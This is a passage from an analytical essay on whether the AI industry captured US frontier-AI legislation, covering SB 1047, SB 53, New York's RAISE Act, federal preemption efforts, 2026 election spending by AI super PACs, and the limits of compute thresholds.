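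In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company thought nobody yet knew enough about AI safety for the state to dictate precautions, and wanted the law to deter companies by holding them responsible after a disaster. It therefore asked him to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm occurred, and to drop a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had been careful enough.

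The August amendments to the bill largely matched these requests. They let the attorney general seek the main penalties only once a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous release. They also removed the new agency and made the quality of a company's plan count in judging how careful the company had been. Wiener said he had accepted many, but not all, of Anthropic's proposals.

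This is the clearest evidence of a company's influence on any of these texts, because the request, the change and the sponsor's acknowledgement are all on record. It is less clear that the public lost. By the benchmark, the change weakened the bill because it left the state with less power to act before a disaster. Anthropic would reply that an agency enforcing untested rules might have made companies spend time on useless precautions. Other critics, including academics and open-weight developers, had complained about the earlier version, so Wiener had more than one reason to compromise.

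On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The same day, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that Kwon's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. OpenAI wanted the bill to fail, so comparing drafts can't show whether its letter had any effect.

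Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it selected models by their size and cost. Google, Meta and many investors had opposed it, but so had several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. If industry pressure caused the veto, it was probably the industry's most valuable success in these disputes, but nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed the bill without that pressure.

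### What was left in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 does not ban releasing dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut them down. A July 2025 draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. The final bill also applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

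Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models large developers* also requires them to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company. According to the National Law Review, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

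Removing the audits made the bill weaker on the benchmark. The experts' report does not justify the removal, because it had favoured outside assessment. A shortage of auditors is also a weak justification, since the audit duty would not have begun for more than four years. Industry pressure is a more plausible explanation, but Wiener may also have given up the audits because he feared a second veto. The revenue test narrowed the bill's scope.

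OpenAI's written request had a more limited effect. In August 2025 the company urged Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept a federal standard in place of its own, but only for incident reports, and only if the federal standard is at least about as strict. Signing the European code doesn't count. The small part of its request that OpenAI got seems more workable than harmful.

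Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI and Meta spoke well of it after Newsom signed it. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, two trade groups whose members include large technology companies, had lobbied against it. Much of the industry would have preferred no law, so it is hard to accept the San Francisco Public Press's description of SB 53 as the industry's preferred law, at least without that qualification.

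### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law exists in three versions. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in March 2025. The legislature passed an amended version, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the rewritten version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

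| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Rewritten, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine for a later violation | 15% of training compute cost | $30 million | $3 million |
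| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |

The bill had already lost its audits and whistleblower protection before it reached Hochul. The amendment then replaced a maximum fine of 5 percent of training compute spending with a flat $10 million, which helped some developers and hurt others. The maximum fell from $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion, stayed the same for one that had spent $200 million, and rose from $6 million for one that had spent $120 million. The change therefore favoured the biggest developers over those just above the spending threshold. This is consistent with entry-barrier capture, though legislators may simply have wanted a figure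 that was easy to apply.

New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes the legislature agrees to make in return for a signature. These range from technical corrections to significant dilutions, according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that Gov. Kathy Hochul crossed out the AI safety bill's original text and proposed a replacement nearly identical to SB 53.

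The industry had asked for something very similar. Julie Samuels, who runs the trade group Tech:NYC, urged Hochul and the sponsors to bring the bill into line with California's framework (quoted in Route Fifty, *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). The Chamber of Progress wanted a veto and said in a letter that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" (quoted in Transformer, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul.

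This circumstantial case is strong, but anonymous sources told Transformer, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had sought, and that the group had preferred some of the bill's original language to California's. If they were right, Hochul was not just following the lobby's instructions. She may have wanted a single standard for the two states, or a law that would be easier to defend against a White House trying to stop states from regulating AI.

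Hochul justified the changes by saying the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the deployment ban, because a developer can't easily tell whether a model's risk is unreasonable, and neither the bill nor any official standard provided a way to determine it. But the legislature could have kept the ban and had an agency define unreasonable risk. Vagueness also doesn't explain why a penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

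Losing the ban was the most important change, and it weakened the law on the benchmark. Without the ban, the state cannot sue a company simply for releasing a model that is too dangerous. The revenue test had more mixed effects. It exempts well-funded developers with little revenue from the heaviest duties, and may also exempt Chinese companies (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law's main penalties apply only to large developers.

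The sponsors won some concessions. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the sponsors got the 72-hour deadline restored. Companies must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can make rules. Gounardes told City & State that New York had "passed now the strongest law in the country".

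The 72-hour deadline covers less than it seems to, though, because the definition of an incident also changed. Under the version that passed in June, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The equivalent clause in the rewritten law applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a model that could help to design a biological weapon, the developer might not have to tell New York until somebody was hurt. Workability can't explain this change, since theft is one of the easier incidents to recognise.

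Some changes made the law stricter. Large developers must now send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, and pay for the new office. A catastrophe now means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from at least 100 in the June version. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the rewritten law is also more prescriptive about how companies govern and reduce risks.

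If industry pressure caused the rewriting, the result looks like weak capture. New York is better off with the law than without it, unless California's law had already achieved nearly everything New York's does. One of Transformer's sources took roughly that view of Hochul's first proposal, and saw little difference between signing it and vetoing the bill.

### Do the laws require anything new?

Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act requires only what leading developers were already doing, so complying takes them little extra effort. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before either law existed, and in May 2024 they and other developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other companies already followed. In the RAISE Act's findings, New York's legislature likewise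 described publishing frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had adopted voluntarily.

But companies can let a voluntary practice lapse. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and didn't publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Both state laws now require the report by the time the model is released. They also penalize large developers that break their own frameworks or mislead the public about them.

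Developers still decide most of what they promise. New York's RAISE Act requires a company to describe how it sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one, but not to set the thresholds at any particular level. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because it can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write vague ones. The Act sets no minimum standards for these frameworks. A bill Gounardes introduced in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *requiring minimum standards for large frontier developer's frontier AI frameworks* (2026), would require the new office to set them by July 2028.

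The European code requires more. Signatories must give the Commission a detailed report on a systemic-risk model before releasing the model, and must normally bring in outside evaluators. Some developers had already used outside evaluators for some models, but none had been required to. Fines can reach 3 percent of revenue, which for a company with revenue of $20 billion is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

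Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's and New York's but adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. That weakens the argument that California and New York had to drop audits because no state could pass them. However, the auditors will mainly check whether a company kept the promises in its framework, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

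### Enforcement so far

By December 2026 there was little enforcement to judge these laws by. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It isn't clear that either has penalised anyone under these rules.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. The state has opened an online registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that failed to register. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the new office review companies' frameworks, which could give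 New York some of the outside scrutiny that the law doesn't require.

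## Can blocking or overriding rules also be capture?

Carpenter's definition of corrosive capture includes preventing a rule as well as weakening one, so a legislature that passes nothing can also be captured. If the public needs outside testing of powerful AI models, and companies persuade legislators not to require it, the public is as badly off as if the companies had got an existing requirement repealed.

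Capture by blocking bills is harder to prove, because most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a veto. Suppose companies oppose 100 AI bills and 95 fail, but 90 would have failed anyway. The companies caused five of the failures, but no one can tell which five from the outcomes alone.

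Sometimes a blocked bill leaves better evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a Utah bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. But the White House is not part of the AI industry, so this is evidence of capture only if companies were behind the letter. White House officials had their own reasons for opposing state AI laws, and some Utah senators may have already disliked the bill.

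Preemption is easier to study than a failed bill because the state laws already exist. Anyone can read them to see what the public would lose and check whether the federal proposal replaces any of it.

### The campaign to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz's version would have taken funding from states that enforced such laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the proposal was clearly going to fail.

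Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that President Trump and House Republican leaders tried that November to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill. This failed too, and by March 2026 they hoped to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Supporters may have kept attaching preemption to other legislation because they doubted it could pass alone, though members of Congress do the same with many harmless measures.

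Trump also acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of which laws were onerous had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

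Legal pressure can work even if no court rules. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI systems used for important decisions about people. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This fits corrosive capture better than anything else in the campaign, because a company acted and the law then became weaker, at least by EPIC's account. But Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it, so they might have rewritten it without the lawsuits.

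Federal proposals to override state AI laws differ a great deal in what they would give the public in return. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to consumers and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act, which they later split into 11 bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November.

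| Proposal | State rules it would override | Federal duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, and penalties on developers for other people's misuse | None directly; it only recommends legislation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on AI development, for three years | Safety plans, audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
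| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Risk plans, incident reports, outside review |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | As in July, plus wider incident reporting and audits of AI that helps to build new models |

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these, so most of the campaign has been, at worst, attempted capture. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the revised bill and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

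### What companies and investors asked for

Companies had asked for preemption before Congress considered it. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily worked with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. The moratorium was broader because it required nothing from developers in return. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the moratorium in the New York Times that June.

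The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future, the super PAC network that campaigns for a single national framework. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*.

Trade groups were less united. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026), but other industry groups opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also fought state laws one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, arguing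 that it would add to a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company had said since its fight against SB 1047 that such rules should come from the federal government, so its call for them to be mandatory is more notable. A mandatory national rule could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could replace state laws entirely. The option OpenAI supports when Congress considers a bill will help show whether it was asking for more regulation or less.

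### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, a network that supports stricter oversight of AI. The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
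|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million | Scripps News |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him | NDTV Profit |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 | NDTV Profit |

Some of these totals are not official. Public First supplied its own spending figure. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future's $125 million is the network's own count for 2025, and its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

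OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. About half of the $80 million on the other side came from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Such a condition has limited effect because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its remaining money for campaigns.

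Meta has its own committees, which focus on state elections. In 2025 it set up one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. That figure doesn't come from filings, and such plans aren't always carried out. Innovation Council Action, a group endorsed by David Sacks, announced a $100 million campaign in March, but almost three months later Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported finding no spending.

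Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, was Leading the Future's first big target. He ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. Money alone can't explain the result, because Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as the opponents listed in the table. His defeat didn't weaken the RAISE Act, since Governor Hochul had already obtained her rewrite.

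The campaign might still have frightened other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). If this worked, it would be very effective at preventing rules but almost impossible to measure, because a legislator who gave up on an AI bill out of fear would be unlikely to admit it. Researchers could compare how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after the Bores race, but voters' growing hostility to AI would have pushed the number up at the same time.

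The race also hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation, and the investor Ron Conway said he would give no more. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The win rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of influence, because a committee can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway.

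Leading the Future lost most of the riskier races it spent on in November. Its affiliates spent millions on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and more than $500,000 on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI law. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so neither group's results can be credited mainly to AI money.

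Donors may be disappointed even when their candidate wins. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and supported state AI regulation. It also backed Obernolte in his primary on 2 June, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Two days later, he and Trahan published a draft that would override state laws but also require audits every six months. Obernolte probably wanted a national law before the group backed him, so its support is better evidence that it liked him than that it influenced him.

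Voters often couldn't tell that the contest was about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the committees praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads may win a politician's gratitude, but a victory won with them doesn't show that the public supports the donors' position on preemption. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

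### Voluntary promises and technical arguments

Companies can also make a law seem unnecessary by signing a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

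If the companies keep these promises, the public gets the outside audits that California and New York removed from their laws. But a company can drop a voluntary audit when it becomes embarrassing, and legislators who think the problem is solved may not require one. Anyone who calls the accord part of a captured outcome would need to find legislators who gave up a binding rule because of it. Trahan, at least, was proposing stricter federal duties less than two months later.

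Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety techniques to resist oversight. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between avoiding the burdens of an existing law and changing what the law will be. Suppose a company trains a medical model on artificial patient records generated from real ones. It can argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the artificial records describe no actual person. The argument is persuasive because the artificial records may also protect patients better.

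Yew and Judge's most important example of changing future law is evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do. Companies describe their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary policies, in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous. They also describe the science of evaluation as too "nascent" for detailed legislation. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that it should help this science mature, and Amodei wrote during the debate over SB 1047 that the science's immaturity was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think the two claims support each other, because more research makes the voluntary policies look more scientific, while the need for it gives the government a reason to wait. Companies help pay for some of that research through grants to academics and other outside researchers.

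The two claims are compatible, however. A test can be good at detecting some dangers and still be too new to write into a statute. Immature science is a sensible objection to a law that prescribes one test for the next decade, but not to publishing test results or letting outsiders repeat the tests, since both would help the science mature. So it matters which duties a company resists on these grounds. Anthropic used the argument against parts of SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 53, which relies on disclosure.

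Yew and Judge explain how the techniques could help a company escape regulation, but they don't show that any did, and they don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people. They come closest to showing that a company escaped regulation with open-source software. Google asked in 2021 for the EU's AI Act to leave it out, and the final Act exempts open-source systems, except in cases such as high-risk uses. Many people outside Google also wanted this, so the match doesn't show that Google's request led to the exemption. The other matches between a company's request and a final text have the same weakness.

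### When should federal law override state law?

There is a good public-interest case for preemption. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, and a disaster it caused would not stop at a state border. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286 and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He said so in a debate with Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

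State laws can also conflict in ways that companies can't resolve themselves. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. But many differences between states are less serious. If New York wants an incident report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, a company can meet both deadlines by sending both reports within 72 hours.

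CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A large company can pay lawyers to help it comply with all these laws, but a small one may struggle, or withdraw from some states. This is a strong argument for blocking or overriding state laws that govern the use of AI, such as rules on software used in hiring, because those laws apply to small firms. It is a weaker argument against the frontier laws in California and New York, which put their main duties only on large developers.

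Yet the June draft would override state rules on how companies build AI models and keep state rules on how AI is used. It would therefore remove more state duties from the largest developers than from a small company selling hiring software. Small developers would get some relief, for example from AB 2013, a California law that requires summaries of training data regardless of a developer's revenue. But anyone who defends the draft mainly as a help to small business should explain why it keeps most of the rules that burden small businesses.

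Regulating only the use of AI may also make it less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field. The developer moves first and chooses how safe and how capable to make the system. In this model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. One interpretation is that the developer does less safety work when it knows the specialist will have to do some. Appropriate standards for both can improve safety and performance. The result comes from a simplified game, not from any actual law, but it is a reason to be wary of removing state rules on development without replacing them.

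CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also leaves out the harm that state laws might prevent, so even if it were right, it could not show whether overriding those laws serves the public.

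The best way to distinguish preemption in the public interest from capture is to compare the protections a bill removes with those it adds. The 2025 moratorium removed state protections and added none. The June draft is much harder to condemn because, for frontier safety, it would have been stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It required regular independent audits and allowed fines for each day of a violation. By the benchmark used for those laws, replacing them with the draft's duties could have been an improvement.

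But a strong replacement for one law doesn't compensate for losing another. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the draft would also preempt AB 2013 and parts of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. An audit of catastrophic risks doesn't tell artists whether their work is in the training data. The federal duties would also have expired after three years, which Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI", unless Congress renewed them. In the meantime, states could not have responded to new dangers in how companies build models.

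Trahan's revised bill would instead set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed. This would protect the public against a weak federal law, because California could keep any stricter rules. But it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they asked for, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while the federal law required audits but allowed 72 hours for reports. The state's law would be stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by comparing the laws duty by duty.

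Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections in a national law and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. That would give companies most of the uniformity they want while requiring the public to give up little. A company whose real complaint is about having fifty different sets of rules should be willing to accept this, even if the national rules are strict.

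## Should duties grow with capability, company size or use?

Many people who disagree about preemption agree that rules should be light for weak AI systems and harmless uses, and strict for powerful systems and dangerous uses. This seems to guard against both kinds of capture, because it would spare small companies the paperwork while still regulating the companies that could do the most harm. But a legislature has to decide which rules apply using something it can measure. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, company size, test results, and what people use the system for.

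OpenAI published an early version of the idea on 22 May 2023, six days after Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that projects above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would probably need oversight by an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", because the risks of existing systems seemed similar to those of other internet technologies.

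That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that these models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and spread quickly, and because developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model.

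The idea now has many versions. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI argued that most developers and open-source models should face minimal extra burdens for AI "at around today's capability levels", and that superintelligence might need something different. OpenAI's models had improved a great deal since it first proposed a threshold in 2023, so this exempted much stronger systems than existed then. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI followed with a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026. Anthropic and Google have published blueprints too, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

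Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The top tier applies only to developers with both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

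So far, legislators have done more to limit the burden on small developers than to impose strict rules on large ones. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This may be unfair to the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers' plans keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, but it fairly describes the laws in California and New York, which let developers set their own danger thresholds. A law that exempts small companies and requires little of large ones creates no barrier to entry, but it could still be corrosive capture.

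### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Two are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

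6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below California's 10^26. The EU would presume that such a model has systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

Compute has advantages as a legal test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and to favour ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training begins. Compute does well on all three. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out. And a numerical threshold gives officials little discretion for a company to exploit, which helps prevent corrosive capture when they enforce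 the law.

Compute is only loosely connected to danger. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. She thought governments were overestimating how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and that their thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, also say that no research shows models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. California first proposed that threshold in SB 1047, and most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

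In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Models like this do better on many tasks when they use more computation while working on a user's question. A threshold for training compute doesn't count that computation. A model that could plan a cyberattack only after an hour of reasoning would have the same training compute whether its users gave it an hour or a second. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding although it was almost certainly below California's threshold.

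Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer can train a small model on a large set of worked answers from a strong model, which gives the small model some of the strong model's skill for a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from its R1 model beat o1-mini on several tests. California's definition counts the compute used for the small model's original training and any later fine-tuning, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train the strong model.

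Even the count of operations is open to dispute. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on a successful training run after spending 2 × 10^25 on one that failed. It has crossed California's threshold only if the failed run counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how the law should treat models that keep learning after release, and warn that states could answer such questions differently. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to lobby for a narrower way of counting. This form of corrosive capture would be unusually hard to notice, because the number in the statute would stay the same.

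A fixed threshold also works less well over time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 400 percent more efficient each year. Even if the compute needed fell only to a quarter each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Computing also gets cheaper, so smaller companies will cross the same threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. Ball warns that some of them may be unable to comply.

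An incumbent that wanted an entry barrier might therefore only need to stop the legislature from raising the threshold. Dickinson argues that American agencies have become so burdened by procedure that they often avoid updating rules. California's agencies can't update this one, because legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

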